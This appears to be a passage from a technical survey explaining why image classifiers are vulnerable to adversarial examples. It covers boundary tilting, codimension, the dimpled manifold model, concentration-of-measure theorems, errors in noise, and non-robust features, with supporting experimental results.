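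A second theorem covers a much larger dataset, 2^d points in two classes, and again shows that a constant-sized perturbation fools a linear network although the classes are at least a multiple of √d apart. For nonlinear networks, Gao and colleagues give a less formal argument. If the line from an image to the nearest image of another class makes an angle θ with the direction in which the network's scores change fastest, moving along the line changes the scores at only cos θ times the fastest rate. As long as the gradient's length stays roughly constant, an attacker who follows the gradient can produce the same change in scores in cos θ times the distance. Two unrelated directions in d dimensions have a cosine of about 1/√d, so a network whose scores depend little on the real difference between the classes is easy to fool.

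The idea builds on *Trust but Verify* (2019), which argued that a network must be fragile if it compresses the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit into 10 outputs. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues studied a different kind of compression, in which a few neurons or directions carry most of the weight, and found that it can create a small number of highly sensitive directions.

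Gao and colleagues report that their theory matches networks trained on ImageNet, but their most detailed test used linear networks with only 12 inputs. In 18 runs selected for perfect training accuracy and for weights close to those the theorem assumes, the trained networks withstood perturbations on average 0.36 times as large as an optimal classifier would, close to the predicted 0.33. In a run where the weights were very different from those assumed, the theory predicted 0.07 but the measured ratio was 0.78, although that network also classified every training point correctly. A network can evidently reach perfect accuracy without relying on the fragile direction, and the theory doesn't yet explain why training usually produces networks that do rely on it.

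## The view that the boundary runs too close to the images

As the nearest-point example showed, two classifiers can label every training point correctly and still differ greatly in robustness. Some researchers attribute such differences to where the decision boundary lies relative to natural images. Most arrays of pixels look like static, and researchers think natural images occupy a thin, low-dimensional set among them, called the image manifold. Training and test images both come from this manifold, so a boundary can separate the classes almost perfectly within it and still run very close to it.

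### A tilted boundary

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, developed this idea for linear classifiers. Suppose an image has only two values, x and z. One class lies around (−1, 0), the other around (1, 0), and z stays within 0.01 of zero. The vertical line x = 0 separates the classes with a margin of about 1. Rotating this line about the origin to z = −0.1x makes it nearly horizontal, so that it passes 0.1 above the first class and 0.1 below the second. Every image is still on the correct side, but the margin has fallen to about 0.1.

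The shortest path across the tilted line is almost vertical. An attacker who starts at (1, 0) moves about 0.1 in z and only 0.01 in x, so the perturbed image is hardly any closer to the other class. For real images, z would be one of many directions with little variation, and random noise would have only a tiny component along it.

Tilting the boundary reduces accuracy only slightly as long as z varies little. If the images follow a normal distribution with variance 1 along x and one-millionth along z, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the classifier's labels for only 0.2% of them.

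To measure the tilt, Tanay and Griffin compare a classifier with the nearest-centroid classifier, which averages the images of each class and assigns a new image to the class with the closer average. Its boundary cuts the line between the two average images, i and j, in half at a right angle. For any other boundary, reflect i in it to get a mirror image m. The strength of the adversarial examples is then

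strength = arctan( ‖j − m‖ / ‖i − m‖ )

For the nearest-centroid classifier, m coincides with j and the strength is 0. As the boundary approaches i, m also approaches i, and the strength approaches 90°. If the boundary passes midway between the average images, the strength equals the angle between the two classifiers' weight vectors, known as the deviation angle. For the line z = −0.1x, this angle is about 84°.

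It is not obvious why training would tilt a boundary this far, and Tanay and Griffin attribute it to overfitting. They used a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained to have the widest margin to the training images. Regularisation allows some training errors so that the margin can be wider. In their first dataset, the left half of each image was noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half. Pushing an image across the boundary visibly turned its right half from black to grey and then to white, so the dataset had no adversarial examples.

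They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, which no classifier can label better than chance. The deviation angle was 3° with regularisation and 87° without it. The unregularised classifier had tilted its boundary along a direction that happened to separate the noise images in the training set, so a barely perceptible perturbation could change the label of an ordinary image.

On the 3s and 7s of MNIST, the boundary's tilt angle grew from 4° under the strongest regularisation to 83° under the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate angle, so some tilt is useful. Beyond that angle, the boundary tilted along directions of low variance, training error fell towards zero and test error rose.

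Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear version of the same overfitting, but they tested only linear classifiers. Some of their results don't fit this explanation well. When they rescaled the pixels before training and chose the regularisation that gave the best accuracy, the angle was over 85°, with a test error of 1.2%. A more thorough rescaling, which gives every direction in the data the same variance, produced an angle of 90° and a test error of 1.5%, and changes of around 10⁻¹⁸ could flip a label. Both classifiers were slightly more accurate than those trained on raw pixels, so a steep tilt doesn't always mean poor generalisation. The rescaling had magnified directions in which the images hardly vary, and limiting the weights afterwards didn't undo this. Deep networks also transform their inputs before most of their weights act on them, which may be why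 ordinary weight decay doesn't protect them.

### Codimension

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) emphasises the number of directions that lead away from the images. If the images form a k-dimensional manifold in a d-dimensional space, the manifold's codimension is d − k, the number of independent directions at right angles to it. A curve has codimension 1 in a plane and 2 in three-dimensional space. If the manifold for one CIFAR-10 class has about 20 dimensions, as some estimates suggest, its codimension is over 3,000.

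A classifier that withstands every perturbation up to ε must classify correctly throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold. This tube has all d dimensions, even though the manifold has fewer. The training images lie along the middle of the tube and provide no labels for the rest of it.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell varied the codimension alone by taking 1,000 points from each of two concentric circles, with radii of 1 and 3, and adding coordinates that were zero for every point. The best boundary is still at a distance of 1 from both circles, but ordinary networks became steadily easier to fool as more coordinates were added.

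This can happen in the first layer of such a network, where the derivative of the loss with respect to a weight is proportional to the input value that the weight multiplies. If that value is zero in every training image, the data never change the weight, so it keeps its random starting value. An attacker can exploit all such weights at once. Weight decay would shrink them towards zero, which fits Tanay and Griffin's emphasis on regularisation.

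Adversarial training labels a ball of radius ε around each training image, but Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that the share of the tube of radius ε around the data manifold that these balls cover shrinks to zero as the codimension grows. Suppose the manifold is a flat plane and the training points form a square grid just dense enough for the balls to cover the plane. Their upper bound on that share is then π/d, or 31% in 10 dimensions and 3% in 100. In high dimensions, most of the tube's volume is near its outer surface, where a point is inside a ball only if it is almost directly above a training image.

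A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training image, is much more robust. Each training image's label covers a region that stretches far out at right angles to the manifold. With data on two parallel planes a distance of 2 apart, 450 training points were enough for this classifier to withstand the attacks at every codimension. An adversarially trained network did worse as the codimension rose, and even with 6,498 training points it didn't match the nearest-neighbour classifier.

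High codimension therefore makes a classifier's errors possible but not inevitable. On MNIST, an attack designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier fooled it, but the altered digits began to look like the target class. The result about balls is also limited by its assumption that a network can behave arbitrarily outside them. Adversarial training makes real networks more robust on unseen test images, so they generalise better than that assumption suggests.

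A boundary that stays far from the images also needs a more complicated network. The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, and three straight pieces are enough to separate the circles of radius 1 and 3. Staying at least 0.9 from both circles takes at least 8 pieces, and staying at least 0.99 away takes at least 23. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that for spheres, the number of linear regions the network needs can grow exponentially with the dimension.

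### The dimpled manifold model

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) proposed an explanation of how training brings the boundary so close to the images. In their example, all images lie on a horizontal sheet halfway up a box, with clusters of red and blue images arranged like a chessboard. When they trained a small network on such data, the boundary lay almost flat along the sheet instead of forming the vertical walls one might expect between the clusters. It dipped slightly below the red clusters and rose slightly above the blue ones, in shallow bumps they call dimples.

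They divide training into two phases:

1. In the clinging phase, the boundary moves close to the sheet. Where the random initial boundary passes above the sheet, images of one colour are on the wrong side, and training pushes the boundary down to correct them. Where it passes below, training pushes it up. Most of the pressure is therefore towards the sheet.
2. In the dimpling phase, which is usually slower, training bends the boundary to the correct side of each cluster.

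If the score changes quickly in the vertical direction, the dimples can be shallow, because even images close to the boundary get the score that training requires. This steep slope lets the network fit the labels without bending the boundary sharply, but it also lets an attacker change the label with a tiny vertical step.

This would explain why the perturbations look like noise, since a vertical step doesn't lead towards images of the other class. Under this model, adversarial training would deepen the dimples. Deeper dimples need sharper bends, which may be why robust networks are harder to train and less accurate on unmodified images.

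Shamir and colleagues could observe both phases in two and three dimensions. For CIFAR-10, they tracked the average distance from test images to the boundary of a ResNet-50 network. This distance fell quickly in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fluctuated without falling further. This fits the model, but the distance was already small before training, as the theorems about random weights would predict. That leaves less for clinging to explain in many dimensions than in the drawings. An average distance also can't show whether the boundary has dimples.

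To find the manifold's direction at real images, they trained autoencoders, which compress an image into k numbers and rebuild it. They then compared the length of each perturbation with the length of its projection onto the directions in which the rebuilt image can vary. The table gives their results for ℓ2 attacks, with the ratios converted to percentages.

| Dataset | Image values | Manifold dimensions, k | Perturbation's length along the manifold | Random vector's length along the manifold | Distance needed if the attack stays on the manifold |
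|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 27% | 14% | 3.6 times as far |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 18% | 20% | 6.2 times as far |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 18% | 15% | 5.7 times as far |

The perturbations are nearly perpendicular to the manifold, but so is almost any vector, because the manifold has far fewer dimensions than the image space. On MNIST and ImageNet, the perturbations were less perpendicular than random vectors. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST differs because even a linear classifier does well on it.

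Attacks that could not move along the manifold needed at most 3% more distance than unrestricted ones, so moving perpendicular to it is clearly enough to fool a network. But if the score were linear and its gradient pointed in a random direction, an attack confined to the manifold would have to go 7, 4.9 and 6.5 times as far as an unrestricted one on the three datasets. The measured factors for confined attacks are not consistently larger than these. Most of the effect could therefore arise simply because there are far more directions off the manifold than along it, and the measurements are only weak evidence that training makes the slope unusually steep in the perpendicular directions. The autoencoders may also have overestimated the manifold's dimension, and for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet they covered only two classes each.

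Salvatore and colleagues object that leaving the manifold can't be the whole explanation, because adversarial examples also exist on it. Attacks confined to the manifold did succeed in the dimpled-manifold experiments, though they needed larger changes, some of which made an aeroplane look more like a bird. The model also doesn't explain transfer, which Shamir and colleagues list as its main open problem. They hope that the common shape of the image manifold will help to solve it.

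### The dimension of a network's perceptual manifold

The explanations so far concern the boundary near natural images. Salvatore and colleagues instead ask how much of the whole image space a network assigns to each class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all inputs that it assigns to c with high confidence:

PM = { x ∈ [0,1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

where D is the number of pixel values. If this set extends in nearly every direction, then any image of any other class is likely to be close to it, and a small perturbation can reach it.

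They sample the set by starting from uniform random noise and changing the pixels to raise the probability of c until it exceeds 0.9, while clipping the pixels to the range from 0 to 1. They repeat this up to a million times with new noise and estimate the dimension of the results in two ways.

The participation ratio depends on how evenly the samples vary in different directions. If λ₁, …, λ_D are the variances along the samples' principal directions, the ratio is

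(Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i²

Three equal variances give 3, while variances of 10, 1 and 1 give only 1.4, because one direction dominates.

The other estimate uses each sample's two nearest neighbours. On a d-dimensional manifold, the probability that the second neighbour is more than m times as far away as the first is m^(−d). The second is therefore more than twice as far away half the time in one dimension, but only about once in a million times in 20 dimensions. The method needs exponentially many samples in high dimensions, so its results for most networks are lower bounds.

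| Network | Pixel values | Participation ratio, network | Participation ratio, photographs | Two-neighbour estimate, network | Two-neighbour estimate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10–11 | at least 412 | 21–23 |
| CLIP, full size | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |
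| Ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | – | – |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 | about 150 | about 24 |

CLIP learned to match images with captions, so its perceptual manifold for a given text is the set of images that match the text closely, here with a similarity of at least 0.6. Real photographs reach only about 0.3 for a simple caption, so this set excludes the photographs that the caption describes. The manifold for a string of random letters had about the same dimension as the one for "a photo of a bedroom", and the samples from both looked like noise.

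Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, higher robust accuracy was associated with lower dimension, and ImageNet networks followed the same trend. The samples from most networks looked like noise. One network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced recognisable pictures for a few classes, including horse (participation ratio 140), dog (133) and deer (80). Even in the most robust networks, the main directions of variation overlapped with those of photographs only slightly more than expected by chance.

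Salvatore and colleagues use a toy calculation to show how a higher dimension could bring the set closer to every image. Take a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, centre it at a random point in the cube, and measure its distance from another random point. Along each direction, the squared difference between two random points averages 1/6. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d of the directions, so these contribute (D − d)/6. In the remaining directions, the point is about √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid's root-mean-square radius R covers some or all of that distance. This gives

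expected squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

With D = 3,072, the first term is about 509 for d = 20 and 2 for d = 3,060. Salvatore and colleagues chose radii between 6 and 30 to match their volume estimate for an ordinary network. With these radii, the total falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. In the real networks, the squared distance from random noise similarly falls from about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets towards zero for the highest.

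But a set isn't close just because it has many dimensions. If R is near zero, the formula gives D/6 = 512 for every d, so a tiny set with all 3,072 dimensions is as far away as a single point. The set also has to be large, and a dimension estimate doesn't measure its volume.

The comparison with photographs is also uneven, because the photographs come from cameras while the network's samples begin as noise. This difference affects the dimension estimates, which reflect how the samples spread out rather than the strict dimension of each set. A network's probabilities change continuously, so any input with more than 90% confidence is surrounded by a small region where confidence stays above 90%. Strictly speaking, every perceptual manifold therefore has all 3,072 dimensions, however robust the network. The same is true of the images that people recognise as cats, since people still recognise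 a cat when faint noise is added.

This starting point matters a great deal for ordinary networks. A million images of pure uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the 3,060 measured for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The search evidently reached high confidence after changing the samples so little that they still varied like noise. This is good evidence that the boundary is close to almost every input, but the dimension estimate adds little to that evidence.

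The correlation across networks therefore doesn't show that a high dimension causes fragility. Robustness could instead lower the estimated dimension, because the search has to move farther from the noise before a robust network becomes confident, which gives the samples more opportunity to acquire a common structure. Adversarial training could also produce robustness and a lower dimension independently. It is the most common method among the robust networks in the comparison, and none was explicitly trained to have a lower dimension. A more direct test would be to lower the dimension without adversarial training and see whether robust accuracy rises.

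## The view that high dimension puts errors near every image

In the explanations so far, the fault lies in the network, which either responds too linearly or draws its boundary too close to the images. In 2018 several research groups argued that a classifier can be fragile without any such flaw. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a classifier that is wrong about even a small share of inputs can have an error close to almost every input, whatever its design. This has been proved for some kinds of data, but researchers disagree about whether photographs are among them.

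### Concentration of measure

On a globe, a cap around the north pole with 1% of the surface reaches only down to about 79° north, so most of the globe is far from it. On a sphere in 500 dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface reaches down to about 6° north. Nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, so 99% of the surface is inside the cap or within 12° of it. Mathematicians use the term concentration of measure for this effect, in which a set with even a small share of the probability lies close to almost every point when there are many dimensions.

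The same thing happens with noise. Suppose we add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. The length of the noise is then close to σ√3072, or about 55σ, but its component along any single direction has a standard deviation of only σ. If a classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong and its decision boundary is flat, the boundary must be 2.33σ from the original image, because 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. Half of the noisy copies are on the boundary's side of the original, so they lie within 2.33σ of an error. With σ = 0.1, the noise has a length of about 5.5 and the boundary is only 0.23 from the original.

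For the noisy copies, the boundary doesn't have to be flat. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that if a set of errors E has probability μ, then

P(a noisy copy lies within r of E) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ)

where Φ is the normal distribution function. The two sides are equal when E is everything beyond a flat boundary. Any other shape, such as scattered pockets or thin sheets, comes at least as close to the copies. With μ = 1%, at least half of the copies lie within 2.33σ of an error and 99% lie within 4.65σ, which is still less than a tenth of the noise's own length.

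Random noise as small as an adversarial perturbation still does no harm, because only a tiny part of it points towards the boundary.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on a problem simple enough to analyse completely in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (first released as *Adversarial Spheres*). Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on.

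The researchers trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it with a version of PGD that returned the point to its own sphere after every step, so all the errors it found lie on the data manifold. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When they repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

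A simpler network shows how a classifier can be so accurate and still have errors near typical points. Its score is Σα_i z_i² − 1, where z is the input after a rotation. It separates the spheres perfectly if and only if all 500 coefficients α_i lie between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, all the coefficients fell in this range. With a million training points, the network again made no errors on 20 million test points, but more than half of its coefficients were outside the range. For a typical point, the 500 terms average out, so coefficients that are too high offset those that are too low. An attacker can upset this balance by moving the point towards the axes with the worst coefficients. Even when Gilmer and colleagues started training from a perfect solution, adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps while the average loss kept falling.

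They also proved a bound that holds for any classifier on this problem. If it gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d

because a cap is the arrangement of errors that stays farthest from the other points. With d = 500 and μ = 1%, the bound is 0.10. Doubling it would require an error rate of about two in a million. The team trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the distance was close to the bound. These networks placed their errors about as well as any classifier could, so they could become much more robust only by making fewer errors.

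The network with no observed errors fits this account less well. At an error rate of one in ten million, the bound would allow an average distance of 0.23 to the nearest error, and at lower rates it would allow more. The measured distance was 0.18, so geometry alone didn't force the errors to be that close.

### Theorems for any classifier

Three other papers from 2018 extended the argument to more general kinds of data.

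Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that images come from a smooth generative model. The model turns a vector z of independent Gaussian numbers into an image g(z), and moving z by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt. The isoperimetric inequality applies to z, and the smoothness of g carries the result over to images. If no class has more than half of the images, then perturbations of length r can change the classifier's label on at least this share of them:

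1 − √(π/2) · exp(−r²/2L²)

At r = 2L the share is 83%. This perturbation is small compared with the image only if z has many dimensions. The theorem also offers an explanation for transfer, which the dimpled manifold model lacks. If two classifiers disagree on a share δ of the images, the guaranteed share of images on which the same perturbation can fool both is only 2δ lower than for one classifier.

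Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, work directly in the cube of pixel values. They assume that the probability density of a class never exceeds a limit U, where a class spread evenly over the whole cube has density 1. If the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to that class, a random image from it is either misclassified already or within an ℓ2 distance ε of another label, with probability at least

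1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

This formula comes from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026), which corrects a misprint in the original exponent. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the formula gives a probability of 99.3% at any resolution. A perturbation of that length changes each value by about 4.6 of the 255 steps on CIFAR-10, and by less than one step on a 224×224 colour image. The theorem is much weaker for the ℓ∞ norm. At the usual limit of 8/255, the formula gives a negative number even for U = 1, so it guarantees nothing.

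Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, cover any data distribution with the concentration property. Suppose that every set with at least half of the probability comes within a distance b of all inputs except a share α. Take a classifier whose error rate is above α. The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose at least half of the inputs were farther than b from every error. By assumption, this half would come within b of all but a share α of the inputs. The errors have a larger share than α, so at least one of them would be within b of this half, which is a contradiction. More than half of the inputs must therefore lie within b of an error.
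2. These inputs now have more than half of the probability themselves, so another distance b reaches all but a share α of the inputs.

For points spread evenly on a sphere or in a cube, and for Gaussian data, b shrinks to about 1/√d of the typical size of an input.

| Theorem | Assumption about the data | Assumption about the classifier | What a small perturbation can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | evenly spread over a sphere | makes some errors | reach an error |
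| Fawzi and colleagues | smooth function of a Gaussian vector with many dimensions | no class has more than half of the images | change the label |
| Shafahi and colleagues | the density of a class has a limit | the class gets at most half of the cube | give a wrong label, if the original label was right |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | any concentrated distribution | makes some errors | reach an error |

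The theorems of Fawzi's and Shafahi's teams don't require the classifier to make errors, so they apply even to one that always gives the true class. If a small perturbation changes that classifier's label, it has changed the true class too, so in data that meet the theorems' assumptions, the classes themselves lie very close together. Photographs can't have classes this close together, because the usual perturbation budgets are too small to change what a picture shows. Fawzi and colleagues similarly conclude that if human vision is robust to small perturbations, a very smooth generative model with many dimensions can't describe natural images.

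Their measurements also show that real networks are far more fragile than the theorem requires. Using a generative model with a 100-dimensional z, they calculated that for any classifier, the labels of a quarter of CIFAR-10 images can be changed by perturbing each image by at most 10% of its length. Changing an ordinary network's labels took only 0.02%, and an adversarially trained network's 0.2%, which are 500 and 50 times smaller. The bound may be loose, but as it stands it explains very little of this fragility.

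### Errors in noise

The distribution of Gaussian noise around a photograph is known exactly, unlike the distribution of photographs themselves. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this fact to test the idea on real networks. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network got 1% of the noisy copies wrong, then used PGD to look for the error nearest to the original. If the boundary were flat, that error would be 2.33σ away. Randomized smoothing uses the same relation in reverse, to turn a share of votes into a certified radius.

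Most of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results were close to this prediction, both for ordinary networks and for networks trained on noisy images. Mądry's adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors farther away than predicted. For one ImageNet photograph, 0.1% of the copies with added noise (σ = 0.08, length about 31) were labelled "miniature poodle". The flat-boundary formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an "indri" at only 0.024, so a prediction for one wrong class may not give the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

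The team also measured the distance from the noisy copies to their nearest errors. The isoperimetric inequality limits this distance without any assumption about photographs or networks, and all five networks were close to the limit. Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes CIFAR-10 networks more robust mainly by reducing their errors in noise. On images with speckle noise, for example, Mądry's network was 81.8% accurate, compared with 62.8% for an ordinary one. This helps to explain how adversarial training can make a network more robust while lowering its accuracy on unmodified images.

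The inequality guarantees nothing about the original photograph, however. The photograph is at the centre of the cloud of noisy copies, and nearly all the copies are about 55σ away from it. A classifier could be right about every image within 40σ of the photograph and still get 1% of the copies wrong. Mądry's MNIST network comes closer to this pattern. It withstands small ℓ∞ perturbations, apparently by rounding pixel values to black or white, but it does worse in noise than an ordinary network. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, against 96.9% for the ordinary network. When noise turned random pixels black, its accuracy was 27.5%, against 81.4%.

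The link between noise and adversarial errors helps test defences, because measuring accuracy on noisy images requires no gradients. Ford's team tested several ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and none improved accuracy on images with Gaussian noise.

The link between a network's error rate in noise and the distance from an image to the nearest error only partly explains adversarial examples. It accounts for the distance given the error rate, but not for why the network fails in noise at all. The near-linear view also predicts a roughly flat boundary at this scale, so these measurements support it as much as the geometric view.

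### Data that escape the theorems

The theorems for unmodified images assume that classes are spread out, which can be false for ordinary data. Suppose a class is spread evenly over a cube with half the side length of the full one. In 3,072 dimensions its density is 2³⁰⁷², and the formula from Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee for perturbations shorter than 26. A perturbation of that length changes each pixel value by an average of 0.47, nearly the whole range of values in the class. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so real classes are much more concentrated than this.

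Shafahi's team also showed that dimension alone doesn't set the limit on robustness. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and ordinary networks became easier to fool, as Simon-Gabriel's networks did on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. But the team proved that doubling the width and height doubles the ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier. It also doubles the length of the image, so the best achievable robustness relative to that length stays the same, and the extra fragility comes from training. The team also compared CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 values per image, with MNIST enlarged to 3,136. CIFAR-10 networks were still far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The team attributes at least part of the difference to CIFAR-10's more varied classes, which are probably less concentrated.

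Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) show in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a classifier can be robust only if at least one class has nearly all its images in an exponentially small volume. An input can withstand every perturbation of length ε only if it lies at least ε inside the region with its label, and in many dimensions very little of a region's volume is that far inside. For example, a ball in 3,072 dimensions keeps only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume when its radius shrinks by 1%. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report evidence that real image classes do occupy exponentially small volumes.

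Pal's team proved that a robust classifier exists if each class is concentrated in a small volume and the classes are well separated, meaning that hardly any images of one class lie within 2ε of the set where another is concentrated. Separation is needed because two classes could occupy the same small volume. Their example places one class in a small cap on a high-dimensional sphere, most densely at the centre, and spreads the other evenly over the rest. A flat boundary around the cap is robust because a step of a tenth of the cap's radius can move only the outermost tenth of the first class across it, and almost none of the second class is near the cap. The density at the cap's centre is infinite, so Shafahi's bound gives no information here. Pal's team note that their theorem doesn't contradict the earlier ones, and that it proves a robust classifier exists without showing how to train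 one.

Other researchers have estimated how much robustness the geometry of real datasets allows. They look for a set that contains a fixed share of the images, to represent a classifier's errors, with as few other images as possible within the perturbation budget. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues found a set that contained 1% of the digits and was an average distance of 6.59 from the others. The average distance to the errors of an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate was only 1.3. Another set, placed along a direction in which the digits hardly vary, contained 0.01% of them and was only 0.084 away on average. The position of the errors on MNIST can therefore matter far more than their number, as the boundary-tilting view would predict.

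Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a general method for such estimates. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best error set they found would leave 18.1% of images open to attack. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) reduced this to 6.3% by using sets with flat boundaries, which leaves room for a robust accuracy above 93.7%. The best real network has 73.71%. The paper concludes that concentration of measure is not an important cause of the fragility of existing classifiers on these datasets. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) objects that real classifiers' errors aren't arranged to minimise the share of images open to attack. When it required the errors to fall on images with uncertain labels, the estimated limits on robust accuracy were lower in every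 setting.

Images may not behave like the two spheres. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) studied an artificial visual task for which they knew the true boundary between the classes. Ordinary test errors were mostly close to that boundary, but adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere. When they confined the attack to the data manifold, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared, and most of those that remained were near the true boundary. On the spheres, by contrast, an attack confined to the manifold succeeded from typical points.

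### Very low error rates

Even when data meet the theorems' assumptions, the guarantee weakens as the error rate falls. The limits below are for Gaussian noise around a CIFAR-10 image, where the noise has a length of about 55σ.

| Share of noisy copies misclassified | Largest possible median distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33σ |
| 0.01% | 3.72σ |
| one in a million | 4.75σ |
| one in a billion | 6.00σ |
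| 10⁻¹⁵ | 7.94σ |

The median distance would reach half the length of the noise only if the error rate were below about 10⁻¹⁶⁸, which is too low for any test on random samples to confirm. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For data such as evenly spread points on a sphere, nearby errors are guaranteed unless the error rate shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions.

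The theorems about reaching an error don't apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and the simpler network on the two spheres made none when it was trained on enough data. Networks that classify noisy photographs are far from error-free. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of σ = 0.15, it classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of the noisy test images.

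## The view that networks learn fragile or overlapping features

The geometric view does not explain why networks fail on noisy photographs. Two proposed explanations concern features, the patterns that a network learns to detect. The first is that photographs contain patterns that really do predict the class but that a tiny change can reverse. The second is that networks store more features than they have room for, so the features interfere with each other.

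### Useful features that a small change can reverse

A network trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that helps, whether or not a person can see it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that this is enough to make it fragile. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as how furry the image looks, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1:

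- A feature is useful if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, so that it correlates with the label.
- A useful feature is robust if E[min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, so that it still correlates with the label after an attacker has done as much damage to it as the budget allows.
- A feature is useful but non-robust if its ρ is clearly above zero but it doesn't meet the condition for robustness, even with γ = 0.

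Suppose the brightness of a large region has a standard deviation of 0.5 across images and a correlation of 0.8 with the label, while a faint texture has a standard deviation of 0.02 and a correlation of 0.9. An attacker can shift either measurement by 8/255, or 0.031. Measured in standard deviations, that shift is 0.06 for the brightness, which lowers its correlation to 0.74, and 1.57 for the texture, which lowers its correlation to −0.67. Ordinary training favours the texture because it predicts the label better on unmodified images, but adversarial training penalises it.

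The definition also includes some features that Ilyas and colleagues didn't intend. If we add a robust feature to a sensitive pattern unrelated to the class, the sum still correlates with the label, and a small change to the input can reverse that correlation. The sum therefore counts as useful and non-robust, although its fragile part carries no information about the class. They acknowledge this gap and argue that their experiments rule out such combinations.

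### A training set without the fragile features

If fragile features in the data cause the problem, removing them should make ordinary training produce a robust network. Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network as a filter. They trained it adversarially on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and took the activations just before its class scores, g(x), as its features. For each training image x with label y, they then built a replacement:

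1. Pick another training image at random, whatever its class.
2. Change its pixels by gradient descent for 1,000 steps to minimise ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂, so that the robust network responds to the new image x_r much as it does to x.
3. Give x_r the label y.

Any fragile patterns from the starting image are unrelated to the label y, so a network can't use them to predict it. As a control, the team repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. The table shows accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images.

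| Training | Unmodified images | ℓ2 budget 0.25 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on the original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on images filtered by the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on images filtered by an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

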